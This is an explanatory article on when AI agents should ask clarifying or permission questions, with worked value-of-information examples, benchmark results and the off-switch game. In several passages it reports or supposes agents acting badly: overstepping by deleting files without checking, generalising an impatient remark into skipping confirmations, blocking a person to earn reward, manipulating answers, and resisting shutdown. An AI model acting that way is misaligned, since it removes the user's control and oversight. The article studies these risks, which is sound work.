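# Are AI Agents That Ask Questions Freely Safer or Riskier?

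## Kinds of question an AI agent can ask, and what asking freely means

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, such as editing files, sending messages or booking travel, rather than only producing text. Its user usually gives it instructions in a sentence or two of ordinary language, which leaves things out. An agent that is unsure what its user wants can guess, hold back or ask. Computer scientists have studied machines that ask questions since at least the 1980s, at first because asking helps a machine learn from fewer examples, and later because it might keep a capable machine from pursuing the wrong goal.

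Suppose a manager tells an agent to "remove the old reports" from a folder that her team shares. The folder holds annual reports going back several years and seven drafts of this year's report, six of which are out of date. "Old" could mean the reports from earlier years or the six outdated drafts.

If the agent guesses correctly, that is the fastest way to do the job. But it may go by date and delete the earlier years' reports, leaving the drafts that the manager wanted deleted. A colleague who needs an earlier report for an audit then finds it gone. Restoring it takes ten minutes if the drive keeps deleted files for a month; otherwise the report is lost. If the agent replies only that the instruction is unclear, nobody loses a file, but the manager has to reword the request or clear the folder herself. If the agent asks which of the two she means, she can answer in a few seconds, provided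 that she is at her desk and the agent asks before it starts deleting.

Agents often misjudge when to act and when to stop. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that were told to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. They cancelled the flight before discovering that no suitable seat existed. The benchmark measures such failures with 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in a pair are identical except for one change, such as a missing detail or a conflict between two records, that makes it wrong to act on the changed task. An agent gets credit only if it acts on the original task and refuses or asks on the changed one, so always acting or always refusing scores zero. The best of 17 models available in spring 2026 handled 59.5% of the pairs correctly. Because a refusal earns the same credit as a question, the score doesn't show how often asking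 would have served the user better than refusing.

An agent can sometimes avoid the choice by taking an action that can be undone. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who wants old promotional emails deleted. The recommended reply offers to archive the emails instead, so that the user can recover them, and to show a list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any. In the manager's case, the agent could move the files to an archive folder, so that a wrong guess could be reversed. Some deletions have nothing to do with ambiguous instructions. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports an accident that the agent attributed to its own carelessness. Asking what the professor meant would probably not have prevented it.

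### Four kinds of query

A query is any request for information or a decision that an agent sends to a person. Queries differ in what the answer settles.

An agent asks a clarifying question to find out what the user meant or prefers, such as "Do you mean earlier years or replaced drafts?" The answer guides everything the agent does next in the folder. The agent has to notice the ambiguity before it can ask.

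A permission request asks a person to approve or reject a particular action, as in "May I delete these five files?" Approval covers only those five files and doesn't settle what "old" means, and a manager in a hurry may give it without reading the file names. The great advantage of permission requests is that a product can require one before every deletion, however confident the agent is. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users of the company's programming agent, Claude Code, must approve each action unless they change the default settings.

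An agent can also apply the answer to a permission request more broadly than the person intended. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), an agent asks whether its user really wants to delete a file permanently, and the user tells it to get on with the job and not ask. The agent deletes the file, then turns this impatient remark about one file into a standing rule by saving a note that the user prefers "decisive action without confirmation prompts".

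Preference comparisons guide an agent's behavior beyond the current task. The agent or its trainers show a person many pairs of outcomes and ask which outcome in each pair is better. From these choices they estimate a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are, by looking for one that scores the chosen outcomes higher. The manager might compare a version of the folder sorted by date with one cleared of drafts. Her choice would affect how the agent tidies folders next month, and perhaps how it tidies other people's.

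The fourth kind is a request for a mentor to choose an action in the agent's place. The mentor can be a person or a trusted policy, and need not be the user. For example, an agent unsure what the firm must keep for an audit could hand the decision to whoever manages the firm's records. Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé, in *A Framework for Learning to Request Rich and Contextually Useful Information*, trained an agent to find objects in simulated homes and let it ask a simulated person to describe its location, describe the goal more fully, or give it an easier subtask. Asking for a subtask is closest to asking a mentor, because the person then picks the next step.

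In practice, agents mix these kinds of question and ask others too. Anthropic used its model Claude to sort the reasons Claude Code stopped work in a sample of 500,000 turns. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. This works as a clarifying question, even though it looks like a preference comparison, because the answer settles the task at hand. Clarifying a vague request accounted for 13% of stops and seeking approval for 11%. Another 21% were to collect test results or diagnostic information, and 12% were to obtain passwords or access. These last two reasons have little to do with the user's wishes.

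### Asking freely

An agent asks freely when it decides for itself when, what and whom to ask, and when nobody limits the number of its questions or penalizes it for asking. An agent can meet either condition without the other. Claude Code may send a great many permission requests in its default settings, but the product requires them, so they are not left to the agent's discretion. An agent allowed three questions per task can choose how to use them, but it does not ask freely because the number is limited.

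An agent that asks freely faces no penalty for asking, but the manager still spends her time on every question. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, build an agent that takes this time into account. Users can set penalties for having to read a question, having to write an answer and receiving the wrong action, and the agent weighs these penalties before it asks. The paper contrasts this with a common approach in which the agent keeps asking whichever question most reduces its uncertainty until it reaches a fixed number of questions or a set level of confidence.

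An agent that asks freely can also choose not to ask. It may over-ask, which means asking when the answer would not improve the action, or under-ask, which means failing to ask when it would. Asking at every step is a different policy and a poor proxy for asking freely.

An agent that asks freely can be compared with one that never asks or one that asks under a limit. Nguyen and colleagues compared an agent that chose when to ask with one that never asked. About a quarter of the asking agent's actions were requests, and in unfamiliar conditions it succeeded two to seven times as often as the agent that never asked. It nearly matched, and sometimes beat, an agent that had full information at every step. This is good evidence that a learning agent can limit its own questions. It is weaker evidence about safety, because a simulated person supplied the information on demand and the researchers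 counted completed tasks but not harm.

A limit can also be an agreed scope instead of a number. OpenAI asks that the agent and user agree beforehand on the goals the agent may pursue, the money and access it may use, and the points at which it must pause for clarification or approval. In one of its examples, a user wants a business trip to London. The agent sets out dates, a hotel area and a $4,000 budget, asks once whether this is right, and can then make the bookings without asking about each one. OpenAI's stated reason is partly safety, since people who must repeatedly confirm trivial actions may start to confirm everything out of habit.

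### From active learning to the assistance game

The study of machines that ask questions began with a narrower problem. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) describes a learner that tries to identify an unknown set, such as all pairs of poker hands in which the first beats the second. A membership query asks whether a particular pair belongs to the set. An equivalence query proposes a description of the whole set, and the teacher either accepts it or returns a counterexample. The number of queries needed can depend heavily on which ones are allowed. With 1,024 candidate sets, a learner that may propose only those candidates can need 1,023 equivalence queries. If the learner may propose any set, it can propose the set of items that most remaining candidates contain. Each counterexample then eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates, so ten queries are enough.

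That efficiency depends on a teacher who can judge a complete description. Angluin doubted that a human expert could do this reliably. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) drops equivalence queries for the same reason, and instead has the learner ask a non-expert to classify examples and give hints in plain language.

By 2010 this work had grown into a field called active learning, in which a learner chooses which examples to have labelled. Settles (2010), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, says the approach is appealing because labelling can be slow. Marking the individual sounds in a recording, for example, can take 400 times as long as the recording itself. In one demonstration, a program learned to tell messages about baseball from messages about hockey. After 30 labels, it was right 81% of the time when it chose the messages it was least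 sure of, and 73% when they were chosen at random. Settles also describes a learner that composed its own images of handwritten characters and sent them to people for labelling. Many of the images were hybrids that contained no recognisable symbol. A learner can therefore choose a question that it rates as informative but that no person can answer.

In active learning, the teacher's answers supply labels, and usually nothing else is at stake while the learner waits for them. An agent in a shared folder needs to learn the user's reward function, which is harder to label, and it can already do damage. The manager would give a high score to a folder with the six drafts gone and the annual reports intact, a lower score to an untouched folder, and the lowest score to a folder without its annual reports. She has never written these scores down, so the agent cannot look them up.

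The agent can have a belief, meaning the probabilities it gives to the different things the user might want, which it updates by Bayes' rule. Say the agent starts at even odds between the two readings of "old", and the manager then remarks that people keep opening the wrong version. If a manager who meant the drafts would be nine times as likely to say this as one who meant earlier years, the odds become nine to one and the probability of "drafts" rises from 50% to 90%. The update depends on that factor of nine, which is a judgement about how people talk, so an agent with a bad model of people will arrive at the wrong probabilities. Nobody can list everything a user might want, so Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a language model propose a limited set of possible intentions and score how well each fits the conversation.

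*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) combines a reward function and belief in a model that researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a robot share one reward function, which only the person knows at the start. The robot aims throughout to make the person's reward high, without adopting the person's desires as its own (seeing someone reach for coffee should not make it want coffee). Learning what the person's reward is helps the robot achieve this aim.

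In their worked example, a person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The robot at first considers every value of θ equally likely, and it can make 90 of one item or 50 of each. Since its average estimate of θ is one half, it expects 90 of one item to be worth 45 and 50 of each to be worth 50, so it should make 50 of each. The person, who can make only two items, then makes two staples. If people do that only when θ is below one third, the robot's average estimate drops to one sixth. It should now make 90 staples, which are worth 75 in expectation, compared with 50 for making 50 of each.

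The person has a reason to help the robot learn. Somebody with θ at 0.49 slightly prefers staples and, acting alone, would make two. In the best joint solution, this person makes one of each, giving up 0.02 of immediate reward, because the robot then makes an even split worth 50 instead of 90 staples worth 45.9. Nobody has to program the person to teach or the robot to learn, since both gain from it. The same reasoning applies to a robot that asks what a button on the coffee machine does. But the paper's experiments tested demonstrations in a simulated grid, not spoken questions. Its best joint solution also requires the person and robot to coordinate their policies in advance, which the researchers call infeasible in reality.

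An early and less formal case for asking comes from *Task-directed AGI*, a page on Arbital, a wiki about AI alignment. It argues that artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with broad abilities, might be easier to make safe if it carried out limited orders than if it pursued long-term goals by itself, partly because it could consult its user before and during a task. Commenters on the page dispute whether an agent could work from predicted answers instead of real ones. The page adds that an ambiguous situation must be "successfully identified as ambiguous". For example, an agent told to delete old files may see no ambiguity, take "old" to mean "dated before this year", and delete the annual reports without asking. Recent evidence suggests that recognising ambiguity is not enough either. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that language models which can recognise a query as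 ambiguous rarely ask a clarifying question when they receive that query directly, and that giving them retrieved background text makes them even less likely to ask.

Whether asking freely is safer or riskier depends on what it is compared with, whose safety is at stake, and what kind of agent is asking. In the example of the manager's folder, asking is better than guessing wrong, but it may be no better than using a product that blocks every deletion until someone approves it, or an agent that archives the files and mentions it afterwards. The manager benefits from being asked, while the colleague with the audit depends on someone else's answer. The agent in this example asks in order to get the true answer, but another agent might have learned which wording gets a quick yes.

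## How an agent weighs the value of a question against its cost

Suppose the agent in the manager's shared folder thinks there is an 80% chance that "old" means the six outdated drafts and a 20% chance that it means the earlier years' reports. Whether it should ask her depends on how much her answer would improve what it does next, and on how much time and effort the answer takes to get. Decision theorists worked out how to compare the two in the 1960s, using a measure called the value of information, which is the expected improvement in the outcome from acting after an answer instead of before it.

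### The decision rule

The agent starts from its belief about what the user wants and goes through these steps:

1. For each action it could take, average how good the result would be over everything the user might want. The best of these averages is the value of acting now.
2. Take a possible question and imagine each answer the user might give, along with the probability of getting that answer.
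3. For each imagined answer, update the belief and find the best action again.
4. Average the values of those best actions over the answers, and subtract the cost of asking.
5. Ask if the result is higher than the value of acting now. Otherwise, act.

In symbols, b(θ) is the probability that the user wants θ, and u(a, θ) is how good action a is if she does. The value of acting now is

V(b) = maxₐ Σ b(θ) · u(a, θ)

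where the sum runs over everything the user might want. If the agent asks question q and gets answer x, its belief changes from b to bₓ. The value of information is the average value after the answer minus the value before it:

VOI(q) = Σ P(x) · V(bₓ) − V(b)

The agent asks question q when VOI(q) is greater than c(q), the cost of asking, which is mostly the user's time and attention. If several questions pass this test, it asks the one with the largest margin. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use "value of information" for the average value after the answer, without subtracting V(b), but they then compare it with the value of acting now, so the decision is the same.

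Suppose deleting the right files is worth 10 to the manager and leaving the folder alone is worth 0. If the drive keeps deleted files for a month, deleting the wrong ones makes a little extra work for her, say a loss of 5. If the drive erases files at once and a colleague needs the wrongly deleted ones for an audit, the loss might be 100.

| Choice | If a mistake costs 5 | If a mistake costs 100 |
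|---|---|---|
| Delete the drafts now | 7 | −12 |
| Delete the earlier reports now | −2 | −78 |
| Leave the folder alone | 0 | 0 |
| Ask at no cost, then delete the right files | 10 | 10 |
| Most that a question can be worth | 3 | 10 |

If a mistake subtracts 5, deleting the drafts now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7. A truthful answer leads to the right deletion, worth 10, whichever reading she meant, so the agent should ask if asking subtracts no more than 3. If a mistake subtracts 100, deleting the drafts now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. An agent that can't ask should then leave the folder alone, which is worth 0, so a question is worth up to 10.

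When a mistake would do little harm, the question prevents an error that the agent would otherwise make one time in five. When a mistake would do great harm, a sensible agent wouldn't have deleted anything without asking, so the question lets it do the job but prevents no harm. Compared with an agent that guesses regardless, asking is worth 22, because it raises the outcome from −12 to 10. How much of the benefit counts as safety therefore depends on what the agent would have done without the question. For the sensible agent, the value of the question stops rising once the loss from a mistake exceeds 40. At 40, acting and holding back are equally good, and above that the agent holds back, so a larger potential loss doesn't affect it.

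The rule also explains why an agent should need more confidence to stop asking when a mistake would cost more. If a question costs 1 and a mistake costs 5, the agent should stop asking once it is about 93% sure which files she means. If a mistake costs 100, it should keep asking until it is about 99% sure.

This calculation depends on accurate estimates. Suppose a question costs 4, and the agent estimates the cost of a mistake at 5 when it is really 100, perhaps because it doesn't know about the audit and so leaves out the effect on the colleague. Its arithmetic will be correct, but it will value the question at only 3 and delete the drafts without asking, for a true expected result of −12.

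### Why a free and truthful answer can't lower the expected result

For an agent that asks freely, c(q) is zero. Under certain conditions, its expected result after a truthful answer is at least as good as its expected result from acting at once, because it could ignore the answer and take the action it had already planned, which would give the same result on average. Picking the best action after each answer does at least as well as that.

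The same argument can be made geometrically. Let p be the probability that the manager means the drafts, and let a mistake be worth −5. Deleting the drafts is worth 15p − 5 and deleting the earlier reports is worth 10 − 15p. The agent takes whichever value is higher, so the graph of its best value is made of two straight lines that meet at a low point at p = 0.5. This graph is convex, meaning that a straight line joining any two points on it never passes below it. The maximum of any set of linear functions is convex, so the argument also works with more actions and more readings.

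An answer from the manager moves p from 0.8 to 1 with probability 0.8, and to 0 with probability 0.2. The average of the new values is still 0.8, because an agent that expected the answer to raise or lower p on average should already have changed p. The expected value after the answer is therefore the height, at p = 0.8, of the straight line joining the two ends of the graph. That height is 10, while the graph is at 7. In general, by Jensen's inequality, the average of V(bₓ) over the answers is at least V(b). The two are equal when a single action is best after every possible answer, and the question then has no value.

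Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set out the conditions for this result. The question must change only what the agent knows, not which actions it can take or the value of each action. The agent must also update its belief by Bayes' rule, and each answer must be as likely as the agent expects.

In practice, a question can violate each of these conditions. If the audit starts at noon and the manager doesn't reply until evening, waiting for her answer removes the option of acting before the audit. The wording of the question can also change what she wants, in addition to what the agent knows.

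Her answer may also be less reliable than the agent assumes, and if the agent trusts it too much, even a free question can make things worse. Suppose a mistake counts as −100 and the manager, in a hurry, gives the right answer nine times out of ten. An agent that knows this will delete the drafts if she says "drafts", because it is then 97% sure. If she says "earlier years", it will leave the folder alone, because it is then only 69% sure. The question is worth 5.2 to this agent, instead of the 10 it would be worth if she were always right. An agent that treats her answer as certain will delete something either way, for an expected result of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. It would have done better to leave the folder alone without asking.

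Language models pose a further problem because they have no fixed list of actions to choose from. They write a few candidates, which change when the model's belief changes. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove a version of the result for this case. Suppose the best and worst results differ by D, and each candidate has at most a probability δ of falling more than ε short of the best action. An agent that writes K independent candidates and picks the best then loses at most ε + (D − ε)δᴷ on average. In the folder where mistakes do little harm, D is 15. If each candidate has a 20% chance of missing the right action (so ε is 0), an agent that writes one candidate can lose up to 3 on average, which is the whole value of the question. With three candidates, it loses at most 0.12. Asking therefore helps an agent only if it can find a good action after it gets the answer.

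### Why information gain is the wrong target

Many question-asking systems use a simpler measure called information gain, the expected reduction in the agent's uncertainty. Researchers usually measure uncertainty with entropy, H(b) = −Σ b(θ) log₂ b(θ), which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 when the agent is certain. The information gain of a question is H(b) minus the average entropy after the answer.

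In the folder example, the agent's 80–20 belief about which files the manager means has an entropy of 0.72 bits, so asking her which ones gains 0.72 bits. Suppose the agent is also unsure why she wants the folder tidied. The drive may be full, people may be opening the wrong version, a new colleague may be starting, or she may simply like order. If these four reasons are equally likely, asking for the reason gains 2 bits. But if she wants the same files gone in every case, her answer won't change what the agent does. An agent that maximizes information gain would still ask about her reasons first, and she would spend time on an answer that doesn't help her.

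A question can also be valuable when it yields little information. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that she means the drafts, but a mistake would lose 1,000. Asking gains only 0.08 bits. If the agent can't ask, it should leave the folder alone, because acting is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −0.1. The question is therefore worth almost 10. An agent that stops asking at 95% confidence would delete the drafts without checking.

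Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of the value of information. The two measures are equal when the task reward is the logarithm of the probability the agent assigns to the user's true intention and messages carry no penalty. Information gain is therefore the right target for an agent whose only task is to know what the user wants, but not necessarily for one that must also act, for example by deleting files.

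Information gain does have one advantage over a calculation that looks only one question ahead. Suppose "old" has four equally likely readings, a mistake carries a penalty of 100, and each yes-or-no question rules out two readings. After one answer, the agent has a 50% chance of picking the right reading and should still leave the folder alone, so the one-question calculation gives that question a value of zero. Two questions together would identify the right reading and have a value of 10. An agent using that calculation never asks the first question, while an agent that follows information gain does, because the first answer gains a full bit. Planning several questions ahead fixes the problem, but the computation required grows quickly.

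### REVOIR: the rule in a working agent

In September 2026, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues turned the one-step rule into a program called REVOIR. It needs no training because an ordinary language model carries out each step when prompted.

In the question-answering version of REVOIR, the agent's belief consists of five hypotheses about what the user means, weighted by how well they fit the conversation. The agent writes five candidate questions. For each question, it plays the user under each hypothesis, writes the answer that user would give, revises the belief and drafts a reply to the original request. It then grades the draft against the hypotheses. The value of asking a question is the average grade minus the cost of the messages. The agent asks the best question if its value is higher than that of replying at once.

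The penalty for a message depends on its length. In the main runs, there was no penalty up to 100 words from the agent or 50 from the user. Beyond those limits the penalty rose steadily, and at twice the limit it equalled the value of a perfect reply. An agent could therefore ask up to ten short questions without penalty. This is a crude way to account for someone's time, since most of the burden of a short question may be the interruption.

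#### Answering ambiguous questions

The researchers first tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 questions with more than one defensible answer. A question like "Who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*?" could be answered with Edmund Gwenn, from the 1947 film, or Richard Attenborough, from the 1994 remake. A language model played a user with one meaning in mind, and a language model also graded the final answer from 0 to 1.

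The agents compared with REVOIR included one that answered immediately and one that used ReAct, a common method in which a model writes out its reasoning before each step and decides whether to ask a question. Another took a vote among several ReAct runs, and another asked questions until its belief was concentrated enough. REIGN, a variant of REVOIR, chose its questions by information gain.

With Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answering immediately scored 0.495. A model that had seen the reference answer and reworded it scored 0.619, which is a realistic ceiling. REVOIR scored 0.553 with 5.6 questions, closing a little under half of that gap. REIGN asked up to nine questions and never scored above 0.540. A user would hardly notice the 0.013 difference in score but would notice three extra questions. With GPT-5.4-mini, REIGN and the agent with a confidence threshold came close to REVOIR's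 score but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. The best score by any asking agent on the small model was 0.564, from a vote among 20 ReAct runs that processed more than three times as much text as REVOIR.

An agent can sometimes avoid choosing between asking and guessing by covering every reading of the question. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reasoned before answering and asked nothing, it beat all of the asking agents built on the same model by listing the actors from every version of the film. This worked because the grading did not penalize length or irrelevant extras. A user who wants one fact may find such a list tedious but can still use it. An agent deleting "old" files from a shared folder can't cover both readings of "old", because it would have to delete both sets of files.

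#### Corrections after the fact

If the user can correct the agent afterwards, the agent can also learn what the user wants by acting. Suppose a mistake costs 5, and the manager is watching and will immediately tell the agent if it deletes the wrong files. Acting now gives the right result 80% of the time. The other 20% of the time, it costs 5 and the agent then gets it right. Acting now is therefore worth 9 on average, up from 7, so a question is worth at most 1 instead of 3.

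Now suppose each message from her, whether an answer or a correction, subtracts 2. Asking gives 10 − 2 = 8. Without corrections, acting gives 7, so asking is better. With corrections, acting gives 9 − 0.2 × 2 = 8.6, so the agent should delete the drafts without asking. If a mistake subtracts 100, acting first and being corrected later averages −10 even before counting her message, and asking is still much better.

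REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct its answers. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran it with the small Llama model at seven word allowances, and the number of questions fell at every one. At the largest allowance, the number fell from 5.6 to 2.6. The total of questions and corrections also fell at six of the seven allowances, but rose for every rival method.

The test was well suited to corrections because a wrong answer about a film does no damage and the simulated user checked each answer against what it had meant. REVOIR also estimates the chance of a correction from its own uncertainty, as one minus the weight of its most likely hypothesis. In the folder example, nobody may notice the missing reports until the audit, and an agent that relies on a correction that never comes will ask too few questions.

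#### Less asking with more reasoning

Many recent models can spend more or less effort on reasoning before they reply, and more effort can lead an agent to ask fewer questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran ReAct with GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of effort, from none to very high. Above the "low" setting, the agent asked very few questions, and its answers improved only a little and not consistently. The trend was similar with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5.

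The researchers suggest that the models use their extra reasoning to compose a better answer, not to check whether they have understood the question. The results fit this explanation but don't establish it, because the researchers counted questions and didn't analyse the content of the reasoning. All three models are also smaller, cheaper ones, so larger models may behave differently. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that an agent will skip fewer necessary questions when it reasons more.

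#### Making breakfast

The other test comes from *ADAPT* (2025), a benchmark by Maithili Patel and colleagues in which an agent prepares breakfast in a text-based simulated home with more than 230 objects. The user has hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or having drinks served first, and the agent's score is the share of these preferences that the final result satisfies. Patel and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to ask questions. Their method, Reflection-DPO, uses a teacher model that has access to the preferences.

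Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR's scores with those Patel and colleagues had published, using the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B. They ran REVOIR with and without examples of other users' preferences in its prompt. In the table below, "known" users are those whose preferences were available beforehand, either for fine-tuning or as examples.

| Agent | Preferences satisfied, known users | Preferences satisfied, new users | Questions per task |
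|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.1% | 36.8% | about 2 |
| Reflection-DPO (fine-tuned) | 44.1% | 42.9% | about 10 |
| REVOIR without examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | about 2 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | about 22 |
| REVOIR with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | about 2 |
| Knows the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

When given examples, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of preferences, compared with 43 to 44% for the fine-tuned model, and asked about a fifth as many questions. The figure for new users is fairer because, for known users, REVOIR's prompt included the full profile of the person it was serving, along with other people's profiles.

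REVOIR with examples also beat the agent that always asked, by about six points. This is consistent with the result that free information never hurts on average, because that result assumes an agent that makes the best use of each answer. Even the agent that knew every preference satisfied only 65.5% of them, so much of the loss came from carrying out the task. The comparison is also uneven because the agent that always asked had no examples. Without examples, REVOIR roughly matched it with one eleventh of the questions, which is the study's clearest evidence that most of the 22 questions added little.

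The decision rule explains only part of REVOIR's performance. The REVOIR figures in the table come from a version that tracks each preference separately, with its own probability. Another version used the same rule but represented its belief as a handful of complete user profiles. Without examples, that version scored 33 to 36%, no better than ReAct. An agent can weigh questions correctly and still choose badly if its belief describes what people want poorly.

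#### Simulated users

A language model played the user in both tasks. To check the simulation on the ambiguous questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked nine members of the university to read finished conversations and judge whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but rejected only 8 of the 18 answers it had rejected. Real users may therefore be easier to satisfy than the simulated one, and might need fewer questions and corrections.

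The researchers also made the simulated user inattentive, so that it brushed off a fifth of the agent's messages with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR still gave the most correct answers when its first answer was final. This tested unhelpful replies, which give the agent no information, but not confidently wrong ones, which can lead it to delete the audit files, as in the example of the hurried manager. No real person answered REVOIR's questions, and the researchers say that testing with real users is an important next step.

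### Learning while acting

REVOIR asks all of its breakfast questions before it starts cooking. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, a 2020 paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues, argues that an agent does better when it mixes asking with acting. On the podcast TalkRL, Shah contrasted two ways to build a helpful system. The first uses one module to work out what people want and a separate one to try to bring it about. The second, which the paper favours, is the assistance game, in which a single policy both learns about the person's reward function and acts on it.

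Suppose the manager is in a meeting until three. An agent that has to learn her reward function before it acts can do nothing until then. An agent with a single policy can make a backup and list the files that each reading would remove, which is useful whatever she meant, and ask its question at three. If she comes out early and deletes one of the drafts herself, it can infer what she meant and drop the question. It also has no reason to ask how she likes files named if it has none to rename. A separate learning module might ask anyway, because its job is to describe her preferences rather than to tidy this folder. CHAI (2020), the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, describes the same shift as information about preferences flowing from person to machine while the machine runs.

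Keeping the modules separate also lets people inspect what the agent has learned before anything acts on it. A single policy doesn't give them that chance, and because it plans its questions and actions together, it may find ways to affect the answers it gets.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) credits the 2020 paper with showing that the two-player assistance game becomes a one-player problem once the designer settles on a model of how the person behaves. The agent then faces a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the hidden part is what the person wants. Asking a question is one more action, which the agent takes when it leads to better results later. Solving this problem exactly would give the best possible mix of asking, watching and acting, but exact solutions are out of reach for all but tiny problems, and earlier experiments had considered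 fewer than 20 possible goals.

Laidlaw and colleagues built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. Both players gain a point when either one correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point when either does so incorrectly. The researchers first trained the assistant with PPO, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error, but it built almost nothing. Most of its blocks were wrong early in training, so it learned to leave the house alone. Doing nothing is also the right choice in the folder example when a mistake carries a penalty of 100 and the agent can't ask.

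The researchers then tried rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed. This barely helped, and they warn that it could be dangerous because the assistant may earn more reward by stopping the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from choosing. A neural network predicts which block the person wants in each position and what the person will do next. A search then uses these predictions to test sequences of moves, as chess and Go programs do. The assistant keeps revising its predictions while it builds, so this doesn't bring back the old division between learning and acting.

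AssistanceZero built about 26% of the house when working with a simulated person, and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built about 3%. Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone.

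These results show that an agent can act usefully when it is very uncertain about its goal, at least where each mistake loses one point and anyone can undo it. They don't directly test asking questions, because the assistant could only move, place blocks and remove them. It learned by watching the player, so when it built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

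The method also needs a good model of the person. Laidlaw and colleagues found that simulated players that only maximized their score predicted real people's behavior poorly. Their best model combined planning with imitation of five people recorded over 18 sessions. A model of how people answer questions would have to cover much more, such as a hurried manager saying "drafts" when she means last year's reports.

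Laidlaw and colleagues propose extending the approach to language models by treating each chat message as a move in the game. A model would have many conversations with a simulated user whose task it doesn't know at the start, and would receive a reward only if the task was done by the end. They expect the model to learn to ask clarifying questions, because the answers would increase its reward, but they haven't tested this.

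*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, extends the theory from single encounters to repeated interactions between a person and an assistant. The person knows the state of the world, but the assistant sees only the person's actions. The researchers measure how far the pair falls short of the best joint strategy in hindsight, and give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for this setting.

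## Why doubt about the goal makes an agent defer, and when it stops asking

An agent that asks permission gives its user a chance to stop it. If the user refuses the plan or switches the agent off, it can't finish the job. As Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." An agent that is certain of its goal therefore has nothing to gain from giving the user that chance.

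*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when an agent would defer, meaning leave the decision to a person. The agent has to be unsure whether its plan is what the person wants, and the person has to be reasonably good at judging whether it is.

### The off-switch game

The off-switch game is an assistance game with a single plan, worth U to the person. Only the person knows U, and the agent has a belief about it. The agent moves first and has three choices:

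- It can carry out the plan without asking, which gives U.
- It can switch itself off, which gives 0.
- It can propose the plan and wait. The person then lets it go ahead, which gives U, or switches it off, which gives 0.

This is the simplest model of a permission request, with refusing the plan and switching off the agent treated as the same thing.

A person who judges perfectly allows the plan if U is positive and refuses it if U is negative. Waiting for their decision therefore gives the higher of U and 0, which averages E[max(U, 0)]. That is at least as good as acting, which averages E[U], or stopping, which gives 0, and it is strictly better than both if the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative. This holds because the person's answer is truthful and asking for it doesn't reduce U.

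Suppose an agent believes a plan is worth 10 with probability 0.7 and −30 otherwise. Acting without asking has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2. A perfect judge allows only the good plan, so asking gives 0.7 × 10 = 7. A judge who errs 20% of the time allows the good plan in 80% of cases and the bad one in 20%, so asking gives 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 30 = 3.8. The table compares this agent with one that is 98% sure the plan is good.

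| Choice | 70% sure | 98% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | −2 | 9.2 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a perfect judge | 7 | 9.8 |
| Ask a judge who errs a fifth of the time | 3.8 | 7.72 |

When the agent is 98% sure its plan is good, it does better by acting without asking the fallible judge. She would catch most bad plans, which saves 0.48 on average, but she would also block a fifth of the good ones, which loses 1.96. With this judge, the agent should drop the plan if it is less than about 43% sure, ask if it is between 43% and 92% sure, and act without asking above that. If she erred only one time in twenty, the agent should keep asking until it was about 98.3% sure.

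When the agent is 98% sure of its plan, acting alone gives the better average result here, but asking is safer. The bad plan goes ahead 0.4% of the time if the agent asks and 2% of the time if it acts alone, which is five times as often.

Sometimes an agent should plainly not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't show the child a big red off switch. For adults they use a more forgiving model of error, in which people err mostly when little is at stake. The probability that the person allows a plan is

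π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where a larger β means a less reliable person. Somebody who wrongly refuses the plan worth 10 a fifth of the time would then wrongly allow the plan worth −30 only once in 65 times. Asking her at 98% is still worth only 7.83, because nearly all of the loss comes from the good plans she refuses.

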